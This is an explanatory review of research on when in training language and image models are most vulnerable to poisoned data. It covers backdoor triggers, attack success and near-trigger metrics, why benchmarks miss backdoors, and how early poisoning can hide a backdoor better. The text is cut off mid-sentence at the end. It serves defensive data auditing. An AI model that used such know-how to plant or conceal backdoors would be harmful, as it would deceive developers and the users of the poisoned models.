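# Critical learning periods and when models are most vulnerable to poisoned data

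## How models are trained and how poison gets in

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A critical period is a window in training during which a temporary defect in the data does damage that later good data does not repair. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term from biology, where it describes stages in an animal's development, after finding a similar effect in artificial neural networks. Developers train large language models on far more text than anyone can read, much of it written by strangers. If harmful documents do more damage at some points in training than at others, a developer with a limited budget for data audits (inspecting, filtering and tracing the origin of training data) may want to spend it on the data used at those points.

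### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in stages, and each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University, documents the whole sequence for six open models, the largest of which has about 375 billion weights.

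Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. K2-Horizon's pretraining text was a mixture of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and other models had generated a large share of it.

Midtraining keeps the same prediction task but switches to a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data, usually while the training steps shrink. The K2-Horizon developers moved the mix toward long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another fully open family of models, whose midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for the next stage. So some of the material that turns a model into an assistant is introduced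 before post-training begins.

Post-training turns this base model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards success. The order of these stages varies. Olmo 3 went through them in the order listed here, while the largest K2-Horizon model started with reinforcement learning and ended with a round of supervised fine-tuning.

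In continued pretraining, a developer gives a base model more next-token training, for instance on legal or medical text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) distinguishes this from midtraining, which keeps some general text in the mix, whereas continued pretraining typically drops it. The paper also notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, so studies that disagree about a "late" phase may be describing different stages of training.

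### Steps, batches and the learning rate

Within each stage, training is a long series of small corrections. At every step the model processes a batch of text, and an algorithm measures the loss, a number that is high when the predictions were poor. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. In its simplest form the rule is

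θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇J(θₖ)

where θₖ stands for the weights after k steps, J for the loss, ∇J for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Production systems use a refined version of this rule, but the learning rate plays the same part in it.

A batch can be very large. Each batch for the biggest K2-Horizon model held 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 34 million tokens in total, and pretraining took 450,000 steps of that size. Developers normally shuffle the data for a phase, so a given document is about equally likely to appear at any step. An attacker who plants text on the web may influence which phase's dataset includes it, but has little control over the step at which the model trains on it. In smaller models, 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor. If that many were scattered over 450,000 steps, the model would train on one about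 every 1,800 steps.

A learning rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. Nearly all schedules begin with a short warmup, in which the rate climbs from close to zero. In a cosine schedule, the rate then falls gradually for the rest of the run. In a warmup–stable–decay schedule, it stays constant for most of training and drops only at the end. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) used this second schedule to train a Tamil language model. Schedules can vary widely even within one project. In the K2-Horizon family, the smallest model finished pretraining at a tenth of its peak rate, while the other five finished at their full peak rate. For those five, the developers then averaged the last few checkpoints, raised the rate to its peak again at the start of midtraining, and then lowered it. A poisoned document in the final week of pretraining would therefore have been learned with small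 steps in the smallest model and full-sized steps in the others.

Schedules also make it hard to learn about timing from ordinary training runs. When the learning rate began to fall in the Agaram run, the developers also changed the data mix and lengthened the passages the model read. The training loss dropped, but the developers acknowledge that they cannot tell from the loss curve how much each change contributed. Data used late in a real run usually has different content from early data and is learned at a different learning rate, so only experiments that hold the other factors fixed can isolate the effect of timing.

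Weight decay also affects forgetting. The K2-Horizon training rule uses it to shrink every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, so the direct contribution of any single step fades as training goes on. With the published settings for the largest model (a learning rate of 0.00014 and a decay coefficient of 0.073), that contribution falls to about 37 percent of its original size after about 98,000 steps, a little over a fifth of pretraining. The step's indirect contribution need not fade with it, because every later step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced.

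Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The K2-Horizon team wrote one about every 250 steps and kept about one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Checkpoints let a developer undo a bad stretch of training. They are also useful for research on poisoning, because an experimenter can load a checkpoint from the middle of someone else's run, train it on poisoned batches, and observe the effect without paying for a full pretraining run.

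### Poison, triggers and backdoors

The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "poisoning" for any attack on a machine-learning system during its training stage. It dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker alters only the data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure. Only data poisoning is relevant here. Poisoned data can enter a language model through the public text it is trained on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that pretraining corpora include public text from across the internet, such as personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online may be contributing to one.

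Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained a model on some documents in which a trigger phrase preceded a change from English to German. Afterwards, the model still continued English text in English, but it switched to German when the phrase appeared.

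Three percentages describe how well such a backdoor works, and an attacker wants all three to be high. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of normal responses to phrases that only resemble the trigger, and it measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger.

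Attack success rates from different studies are not always comparable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that they later trained to operate a computer's command line, and report a success rate of 92.7 percent for one kind of trigger in their largest model. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted behavior. This is a sensible measure for an agent that will meet the trigger many times, but it gives a higher figure than a single attempt would. The rate also depends on when it is measured. In the same experiments, it was low straight after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, and it rose once clean fine-tuning had taught the model that format. A low attack success rate on a base model is therefore weak evidence that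 the poisoning failed.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they do not contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored model and its clean original through eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. At their largest model size, Hu and colleagues found average scores of 58.5 percent for poisoned models and 58.3 percent for the unpoisoned one. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because even a tester who knew it was three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have 125 trillion combinations to try.

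Some poison works without a trigger. An attacker can try to degrade a model on every input, which NIST calls availability poisoning and notes that standard performance metrics usually detect. Other poison changes the model's behavior only on ordinary inputs of a certain kind. For example, if a corpus contained many documents praising one obscure brand of kettle, the trained model might recommend that brand to every user who asked about kettles. General benchmarks would probably not reveal the slant, but anyone could find it by asking about kettles, without having to guess a secret phrase. Results about backdoors may not apply to this kind of poison, because the slant appears in ordinary use, where later training on the same subject can contradict it.

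### What "most vulnerable" can mean

A training phase can be vulnerable to poisoning in several ways. The review by Fendley and colleagues treats an attack's success, the amount of poison it requires, its persistence and its stealth as separate quantities. When comparing phases, it also helps to distinguish persistence through further training of the same kind from persistence through post-training, and to consider who can access the data.

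| Measure | Question about a phase | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | How little poison does it take for the model to learn the behavior? | Attack success rate against the number of poisoned documents seen |
| Retention | How much of the behavior remains after further clean training? | Attack success rate at later checkpoints |
| Survival | How much remains after post-training? | Attack success rate in the finished assistant |
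| Difficulty of detection | How hard is it to find the poisoned documents, or the behavior itself? | Performance of data filters; clean and near-trigger accuracy |
| Access | Can an outsider get text into this phase's data? | Origin of the data and control over its sources |

The first four depend on the model, the training recipe and the poison. Access depends on how a developer collects data, and it can matter more than the rest. A handful of poisoned documents might do lasting harm in some phase, but there is little danger if no outsider can add them.

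Poisoning at a given phase of training can be the most dangerous on one measure and the least dangerous on another. Souly and colleagues tested a language-switching backdoor by taking a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the end of its pretraining, training it on five poisoned batches, and then finishing its schedule on clean data. Immediately after the poisoning, the attack success rate was high, but phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. During the clean training, the attack success rate slowly declined, while near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100 percent, meaning that similar phrases almost never set off the backdoor. Poison with no clean training after it would therefore leave a stronger backdoor that a tester would be more likely to stumble on, while a long clean stretch would make the backdoor weaker but better hidden. Souly and colleagues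 count this concealment as an advantage of poisoning early. The experiment followed one behavior in one model for about a thousand steps, so it establishes that the two measures can move in opposite directions but not how far they would diverge over a full run.

### Two opposed intuitions

Intuitively, early data should matter most, because everything the model learns afterwards builds on it. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) call a version of this effect primacy bias. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of the run and mostly on English for the second. These models predicted English less well than models that had started with English, but the latter had also seen more English in total, so order was not the only difference. In smaller experiments on images, they first trained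 networks on randomly assigned labels. Networks of every size later did poorly on that early material, but the small ones still learned the real task less well, a handicap that nearly vanished in sufficiently large networks. Liu and colleagues added code to pretraining at different times and found that models could absorb a high proportion of code if it came early, and that raising the proportion later did not make up for a late start. They attribute this to a "plasticity window" during which a model's internal representations remain easy to reshape.

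Late data could instead matter most, because the model has the least time to forget it. A document from the first week of pretraining is followed by hundreds of thousands of updates, compared with few for one from the last week, and each update may overwrite what the model learned from it. The slow decline of the language-switching backdoor under clean training is consistent with this. But if the learning rate has fallen by then, a late document also changes the weights less. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, poison concentrated at the end worked very well at a constant learning rate, given enough poisoned examples, but failed when the rate declined toward zero.

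The two intuitions concern different kinds of damage, so they conflict less than they seem to. Primacy bias is a lasting handicap in learning new material, and it can persist after the model has forgotten the data that caused it. A backdoor is a specific association between a trigger and a behavior, and it is harmful only while the model retains that association. Early data could therefore pose the greater risk of primacy bias, and late data the greater risk of backdoors.

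## Lasting damage from early defects in image networks

The best-known evidence that early data can do lasting harm comes from image classifiers, networks that learn to name what a picture shows. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) gave such networks a temporary visual defect early in training, then removed it and checked whether the networks ever caught up. The experiment was modeled on childhood cataracts. Surgeons can remove a cataract, but how well the child then sees depends on how early the cataract formed and how long it stayed.

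### Blurring the first epochs

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes. For the first t₀ epochs, or full passes through the 50,000 training images, Achille and colleagues blurred every image by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. This destroyed the fine detail but kept the broad shapes and colors. They then trained on sharp images for another 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of clean training regardless of how long the blur had lasted.

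A network first trained on blurred images recovered if the blur ended early enough. If the blur continued past roughly epoch 40 to 60, the final network performed much worse than one trained only on sharp images, with up to three times the error rate.

A longer blur also ends later, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of duration and timing. Another experiment fixed the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blurs that began well after that did little or no lasting harm.

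Achille and colleagues compare both results with older data on kittens. In one set of studies, researchers kept one of a kitten's eyes closed from birth and tested its sight when they opened the eye. Longer closures led to poorer sight, and the curve resembles the one for networks with ever longer blurs. In another study, researchers closed one eye for only 10 to 12 days at different ages and counted cells in the visual cortex that had lost their connection to it. That curve peaks early, like the one for the 40-epoch blur. The resemblance is loose, because the comparison sets epochs against days and classification errors against eyesight or cell counts, with the vertical axes rescaled to match. Achille and colleagues do not present their networks as models of the brain. They point out that biologists attribute critical periods to biochemical changes that open and close windows of plasticity,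 and that an artificial network has no biochemistry, so a sensitive window can evidently arise from the learning process alone.

### Which defects leave a mark

Other defects did far less damage than blur, and these controls matter more for poisoning than the main result does. In one control, the network saw every image upside down during the defective phase. In another, the experimenters permuted the labels, for example by calling every ship a frog. Both kinds of network quickly returned to normal accuracy once the defect ended, almost regardless of how long it had lasted.

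When random noise replaced every image, so that the network could only memorize which pattern went with which label, some damage remained, but less than after blur, even though a blurred photograph contains more information than noise. Achille and colleagues reason that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that they have no fine structure. The filters in the network's first layer fit this account. After ordinary training, many of them respond to fine detail. After a long period of blur, they were all smooth, and they stayed smooth through the clean epochs that followed.

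Whether an early defect does lasting damage therefore depends on the level at which it acts. Blur changes the low-level statistics of images, on which every later layer depends. Flipped images still have edges and textures, and permuted labels don't change the images, so the network can keep most of the features it has learned and change only how it uses them.

A replication with many more defects supports part of this. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested 17 standard image corruptions at moderate strength. Changes in brightness or color saturation left no gap in final accuracy. Fog, snow and several kinds of blur reduced it by less than two percentage points, while pixelation, heavy image compression and distortion like that of frosted glass reduced it by more. The ranking depended on strength. Gaussian noise was among the more harmful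 corruptions at moderate strength but the least harmful of the three that Pawlak tested at high strength, where pixelation was worst.

### How permanent the damage is

The effect occurs in several kinds of network. Achille and colleagues found it in a plain fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and in a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, where the critical period was sharper. The damage was greater in deeper networks. Some of the same researchers later found critical periods even in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze with equations. Replacing the basic training rule with Adam, a common refinement that rescales each weight's step, made little difference. Without weight decay, the critical period was shorter and sharper, and stronger decay lengthened it until the network no longer trained properly.

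The most serious alternative explanation is that these networks failed to recover because their learning rate had become too small. In the main experiment the rate fell by 3 percent every epoch, so a network blurred for 60 epochs began clean training at about 16 percent of the original rate, and one blurred for 100 epochs began at about 5 percent. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant rate and still found a critical period, though it lasted longer. But that rate was 0.001, which the falling schedule, starting from 0.05, reaches only after nearly 130 epochs. The check therefore shows that the effect doesn't require a falling rate, but leaves open whether the damage would survive clean training at a high rate. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), which shares two authors with the first study, used the same constant rate for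 a related experiment and called the outcome inconclusive because the networks ended with almost twice the usual error.

Pawlak reproduced the lasting damage, then tested whether resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the defect ended would help. This almost closed the performance gap. Higher restart rates led to better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 defective epochs, when the original schedule would still have used a higher rate, widened the gap.

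Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They treat critical periods as one form of primacy bias and concentrate on the effective learning rate, which for plain gradient descent is

η / ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. As the weights grow, a step of a given size changes the network's behavior less. The researchers trained networks on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on all of it for 70 more. Networks that start with a small subset usually end up less accurate. When the team stopped the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, all three groups reached the same accuracy. The early data in this experiment was scarce rather than blurred, but the remedy is the same as Pawlak's. The damage that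 Achille and colleagues describe as permanent is permanent under the schedules they used.

Raj and Gandhi (2025) claim in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* that early blur is good for a network. They blurred images heavily for 13 epochs and mildly for 27, then trained for 160 epochs with about a fifth of the images still blurred. In a ResNet-18, the error on ordinary test images rose from 5.24 to 6.92 percent, while the error on images corrupted by noise, weather effects and the like fell from 25.03 to 18.78 percent. The early blur probably did not cause most of this improvement. In a separate comparison, blurring a fifth of the images throughout training, without the early phase, reduced the error on corrupted images from 24.60 to 18.02 percent, and the full method reduced it only slightly further, to 17.58. Whether the full method damages a network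 depends on the test, since it raised the error on clean images but lowered it on corrupted ones.

### Fisher information and lost plasticity

Why would a network become harder to change? Achille and colleagues looked for an answer in Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. The full quantity is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, far too large to compute, so they used its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

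tr(F) = E_x E_{y∼p_w(y|x)} [ ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖² ]

Here p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to label y for image x. To estimate the trace, one takes an image, draws a random label from the network's own probabilities, and computes how steeply the logarithm of that label's probability changes as the weights change. The trace is the squared length of this gradient, averaged over many images and labels (the two E's). When the trace is large, small changes to the weights alter the predictions a lot. A weight that contributes almost nothing to the trace could be deleted with little effect, which is why Achille and colleagues interpret the trace as the strength of the network's working connections.

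In Achille and colleagues' experiments, the trace rose steeply while accuracy was climbing fast, then fell as accuracy leveled off, even though accuracy was still increasing slowly. Sensitivity to a temporary blur followed much the same curve. In a network trained on sharp images, most of the information was in the middle layers. In one that saw blurred images until epoch 100, more of it was in the upper layers, and it stayed there after the images became sharp. If the blur ended earlier, it partly shifted back toward the middle layers. Achille and colleagues call this ability to redistribute information "Information Plasticity", and they claim that the fall in the trace marks its loss.

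The evidence for that claim is a correlation, because the researchers did not raise or lower the trace to see whether sensitivity to blur changed with it. They fitted one curve to the other using an exponential formula with three adjustable constants, which can easily match two curves that each rise and then fall. Some decline in the trace would also appear in any network that becomes confident, whether or not it has become harder to change. A network that is nearly certain of its answers produces small gradients on labels drawn from its own predictions. With ten classes, the part of the trace that comes from the output probabilities is about 45 times smaller when the network gives one class 99 percent than when it gives each class 10 percent.

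Later work suggests that the trace is a less dependable sign of trouble. Golatkar and colleagues varied when networks received weight decay and found that those with a higher peak trace tended to have better final accuracy (correlation 0.92). They acknowledge that the earlier blur experiments had shown the opposite relation. The final value of the trace did not correlate significantly with accuracy (0.29). In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies had suggested a link between early curvature and final accuracy without testing it directly. They tested it by adding a penalty that kept the trace low. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 with too low a learning rate reached 71.3 percent accuracy without the penalty and 79.7 percent with it, compared with 76.9 percent at a well-chosen learning rate and no penalty. The penalty had to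 start early to have its full effect.

This is causal evidence about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the trace controls how much harm a blur does. The penalty also slowed the learning of mislabeled examples more than that of correctly labeled ones. This finding is closer to poisoning, and it suggests that a network's state early in training can affect how readily it memorizes a minority of bad data.

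### Missing data and the end of the period

Critical periods also appear when training is spread over many devices. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to devices such as phones, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results. Yan, Wang and Li (2021), in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, simulated 64 devices, 12 of which took part in each round. At first every device used only part of its data, and at a chosen round they all switched to the full set. If they switched after about round 20, final accuracy stayed lower however long training continued. The pattern held at two constant learning rates, though both were lower than the starting rate of the main runs. A federated version of the Fisher trace, computed as a weighted average over the devices, showed the same early rise and later fall.

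The reverse arrangement did little harm. When devices used all their data early and a quarter of it afterwards, the model was about as accurate as one trained on all the data throughout. But these experiments tested missing data, and experiments with harmful data in federated learning suggest the opposite pattern. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) and *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) both report that poison from early rounds tends to fade under later clean training, while late poison is more effective.

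If defenders wanted to guard a critical period, they would need to know when it ends. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, offer a way to find out during a single training run. They compute how far the weights have turned away from their random starting values,

1 − (θ⁰ · θⁱ) / (‖θ⁰‖ ‖θⁱ‖)

where θ⁰ is the list of all weights at the start and θⁱ the list after epoch i. This distance grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The method fits a straight line to the most recent five epochs, on axes scaled to their maximum values, and declares the period over when the slope drops below 45 degrees, a threshold that the researchers took from their initial experiments.

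To test the method, the researchers trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of every image per epoch, and cut this to one copy at a different epoch in each of 200 runs. Keeping the extra copies past epoch 24 of 200 improved accuracy little, and the slope rule gave the same epoch. On five image datasets, dropping the extra copies at the point given by the rule saved between 49 and 66 percent of training time. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.0.

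These numbers describe when additional good data stops being worth using, and bad data could still do harm after that point. The timing also varies by training technique. When Golatkar and colleagues applied different techniques in short windows, weight decay helped mainly in the early epochs, while altered copies of images helped almost equally at any time. Late data can also matter considerably. Fukase and colleagues cut the training data to 1 percent per epoch after the critical period, then restored the full set for only the final epoch. That epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 on the harder CIFAR-100.

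### From blurred images to planted associations

A blur lasting 40 epochs means two million degraded images in a row. By contrast, the 250 documents that can plant a simple backdoor in smaller language models would be only about one in seven million of the text sequences used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. That is too small a share to deprive a model of ordinary text the way blur deprived the image networks of fine detail. The developer's own mistakes could do that. If faulty software stripped the punctuation from every document in the first tenth of pretraining, the situation would be much closer to the blur experiments. Those experiments are therefore a reason to check the general quality of early data, but a much weaker reason to search it for a few planted documents.

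Achille and colleagues also measured harm differently, by accuracy on ordinary test images, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. Their finding that late defects do little harm therefore does not mean that late data is safe. If anything, their results with permuted labels suggest the opposite. Even after a long phase of training on the wrong labels, a network still learned the right ones once they were corrected. It can easily attach a new response to features it already has, long after the window for learning fine detail has closed, and a backdoor requires little more than that. On this evidence, networks could readily learn from poisoned data at any point in training.

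The same control also does not show that clean training will remove every false association a model learns early. The network unlearned the wrong labels because every later image contradicted them. Clean text seldom contains an attacker's trigger, so it does not directly contradict a backdoor, and any forgetting is a side effect of learning other things. Poison without a trigger, such as the slant toward one brand of kettle, is closer to the wrong labels.

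Pawlak's last experiment most closely resembles an attack. He corrupted the images of only one, two, five or all ten classes during the defective phase. When the defect affected only some classes, overall accuracy could remain high while most errors involved those classes, and the network often misclassified images from the unaffected classes as members of the corrupted ones. Such localized errors are harder to notice than a general decline. But Pawlak corrupted every image in the chosen classes, and the errors appeared on ordinary inputs. The paper does not include a backdoor experiment, which would test whether pixelating a picture later causes the network to assign it to a class that had once been pixelated.

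The learning rate result may apply beyond image networks, since it concerns how training works and not what the images contain. Early damage persisted when clean training continued at a low learning rate and mostly healed when the rate was high. Many language models spend most of pretraining at or near their peak rate, so they may repair early defects better than the image networks did. Defects introduced as the rate falls are followed by less high-rate training, but they also change the model less. Image experiments can't settle how much that smaller effect would offset the reduced opportunity for repair in the case of a backdoor.

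Finally, a model may have several critical periods. LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that each feature has its own, at whatever point in training the feature takes shape. He trained a small language-model-style network to add numbers modulo 9,973, varying only the order of the examples. With a fixed order, the network reached 99.5 percent accuracy on unseen sums. With a fresh shuffle every epoch, it was still at 0.3 percent after 5,000 epochs. The structure of the successful solution was visible within the first 30 epochs. LeDoux infers that a feature which begins to form halfway through training would be most open to influence then, so auditing only the start of a run would miss it. His network had only one thing to learn, so the experiment could not show two features with different critical periods. But language models do acquire abilities at different times, so the first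 epochs of an image classifier are a poor guide to when a language model is most vulnerable to a backdoor that depends on a late ability, such as following instructions.

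## What language models keep from early and late training data

Blurred images early in training had lasting effects on image networks. To find out whether early data has lasting effects on language models too, researchers have borrowed a test from the study of human language learning. People who start a second language in early childhood usually master it better than people who start as adults. Children who lose all contact with their first language may forget it completely, as Korean children adopted by French families did, while adults who emigrate seldom do. Some linguists attribute both effects to a biologically timed loss of plasticity as the brain matures. Others think learning itself causes both effects by making a learner progressively harder to change. Artificial networks don't mature, so a network that showed the human pattern would support the second view.

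### Learning a second language late

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained small text models on German or Finnish and then on English, with six passes over 600 million tokens in each language. Comparison models received the same text but alternated between the two languages from the start. The models that started English later did as well as the comparison models in English or slightly better, whereas a critical period would have made them worse. The tests measured how well the models predicted new text and how often they assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

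Models trained first on English lost almost all of it after the switch to German or Finnish, unless they kept receiving some English alongside the new language. Training on the first language for 48 passes instead of six gave little protection, and the language still deteriorated badly. Long use of a language protects it in people, so the models differed from people both in how much they forgot and in how little longer training helped.

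Constantinescu and colleagues could create a critical period artificially by adding a penalty to the loss when the second language began:

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + λ·R(θ)

Here L₂ is the ordinary prediction loss on the second language, R grows as the weights move away from their values at the end of training on the first, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R scales each change by Fisher information, so it most strongly protects the weights that the first language depends on. The models kept their first language but hardly learned English when λ was large, and learned English but lost their first language when it was small. A loss of plasticity can therefore produce both human effects together, but ordinary training did not cause such a loss in these models.

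That conclusion is limited because training on the second language began with a new optimizer, which probably restarted the learning rate too. Pawlak's image networks largely recovered from early defects when he restarted their learning rate. A model might learn a second language less well if the language were introduced late in a single schedule, when the learning rate was already low.

Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, ran a similar test on HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabeled recordings, using recordings of parents talking to small children. They stopped training on Japanese or French at ten different points, between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then trained every model on English for 120,000 steps and tested whether it could tell apart sounds such as "dig" and "dog". Models that started English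 later did equally well or better. When English came first, models trained on it for longer lost more of it.

One result from Koga and colleagues does resemble a lasting handicap. Models that began with another language never matched those trained only on English, despite the same number of English training steps, and they did worse after a short first phase than after a long one. But the bilingual models also went through an extra round of HuBERT's training procedure, which the researchers suggest may itself have lowered performance.

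### Traces of a forgotten language

Performance tests can miss what a network retains. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognizers on one language, switched them abruptly to another, and examined their internal layers. In a typical case, the switch was from German to French. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent, about the level that the model's text-predicting part reached with scrambled audio. Accuracy on French eventually rose to 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for a model trained only on French. By these measures, the model had lost its German, and learning German first had not harmed its French.

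The lowest four of the encoder's twelve layers, which process raw sound, still organized German recordings slightly more as a German model would. When retrained on German, the model reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so most of the advantage came from German specifically. Replacing the lowest layers with those of a French-only model removed more of this advantage than replacing any others. The researchers had trained the model without the usual decline in learning rate, so shrinking updates cannot explain why the traces of German persisted.

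The location of the traces agrees with the image experiments, where blur affected low-level features and did lasting damage, while upside-down pictures did not. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that learning alone can produce critical-period effects. If a critical period requires lasting damage, their evidence supports a weaker claim, because performance in French did not suffer. With more exposure to the first language, the trace peaked on average after 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then slowly declined.

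A model can fail every test of an ability and still relearn it faster than a model that never had it. A few more poisoned documents might likewise quickly restore a backdoor that had faded below detection. This is speculation, since the experiment was on speech sounds and a backdoor may depend on different layers.

### Abstract data at the start

The effects of early data mostly faded in these language experiments. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) found a case where early data had a lasting benefit, in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. That early data contained no natural language. Each example was a series of instructions to put a symbol on top of a pile or take the top one off, and the model had to list the symbols left.

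The researchers trained a model with 135 million weights on this data for a phase roughly 1 percent as long as its language pretraining. They placed the phase before the language data, after it, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through it. The language schedule paused during the phase and then resumed, so every model received the same text at the same learning rates. They then fine-tuned each model on questions that require several facts, such as where the mother of a book's author was born.

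The average gain was largest when the abstract data came first, smaller when it came in the middle of pretraining, and absent when it came at the end. In the main experiments, starting with the abstract data raised scores on one set of questions by up to 3.9 points out of 100. This advantage appeared at every checkpoint the team tested during 2.7 billion tokens of language training. But the models predicted ordinary text about as well with or without the abstract data, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the effect.

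The benefit depended on the specific rule the abstract data taught. When the researchers changed the rule so that the model had to remove the oldest symbol instead of the newest, the language loss was again similar but the gains disappeared. In a smaller experiment, they replaced the trained weights with random values that had the same average and spread. This preserved only a little of the benefit, so the early phase had done more than set the average and spread of the weights.

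The end-of-training comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of timing, because abstract training at that point may have damaged the model's language ability, with no further text to repair it. In a small controlled experiment, abstract training at the end reduced accuracy on four-step problems below that of a model trained only on language. Abstract data inserted mid-training gives better evidence for an effect of timing, because language training followed it and it still helped less than an initial phase. However, all of these models were small, and the timing experiments used only one kind of abstract data.

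### How a particular text fades

Being able to answer harder questions is different from retaining a passage. Two studies from 2024 measured how long individual texts leave a mark on a model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. They wanted to know how much better a model predicts a passage because it trained on that passage. A low loss isn't enough to establish this, since some passages are easy and models get better at predicting all text as they train. They therefore compared the improvement on each batch with the improvement on text that the model never saw:

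memorization = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Y is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a set of passages, where g marks the batch used at step g and ∞ marks the unseen text. The subscripts show which checkpoint is measured, with g−1 for the last one before the model trained on the batch and c for a later one. Suppose that Y rises by 12 for the batch and by 10 for the unseen text between those two checkpoints. The difference of 2 is the effect of training on the batch.

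Lesci and colleagues found that memorization, measured immediately after training on a batch, was strongest early in the run and rose and fell with the learning rate. Much of it then faded, and by the end of the first pass through the data, many earlier batches had left no statistically detectable trace. The most recent batches had left the strongest traces. The researchers suggest that large training steps make the model memorize new text more strongly but also overwrite more old text, while the smaller steps late in training do less of both. Larger models memorized more and retained it longer. The researchers recommend using early batches for text that a developer wants to train on but doesn't want the model to memorize.

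Pythia's developers had earlier found no effect of position, and Lesci and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to different measures and statistics. Their main analysis covers only the first pass through the data, which ended at step 95,000 of 143,000, when the learning rate was still well above its final value. The finding that models strongly retained the last batches of that pass therefore doesn't show what happens when the rate approaches zero.

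In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) controlled the timing by inserting 120 generated passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the training data of OLMo, an open language model. They resumed normal pretraining from checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, some in ten paraphrases, and some once. After every step, the researchers measured the model's probability for key phrases from the passages.

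Each exposure raised that probability, and further training on other text lowered it again. The immediate rise was about the same at all three stages. It was larger in the model with 7 billion weights than in the one with 1 billion. The subsequent forgetting followed the rule

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a·log(t₂/t₁)

where R(t) is the fraction of the gain that remains t steps after its peak and a is the rate of forgetting. Under this rule, a model forgets as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The measured values of a for the larger model were:

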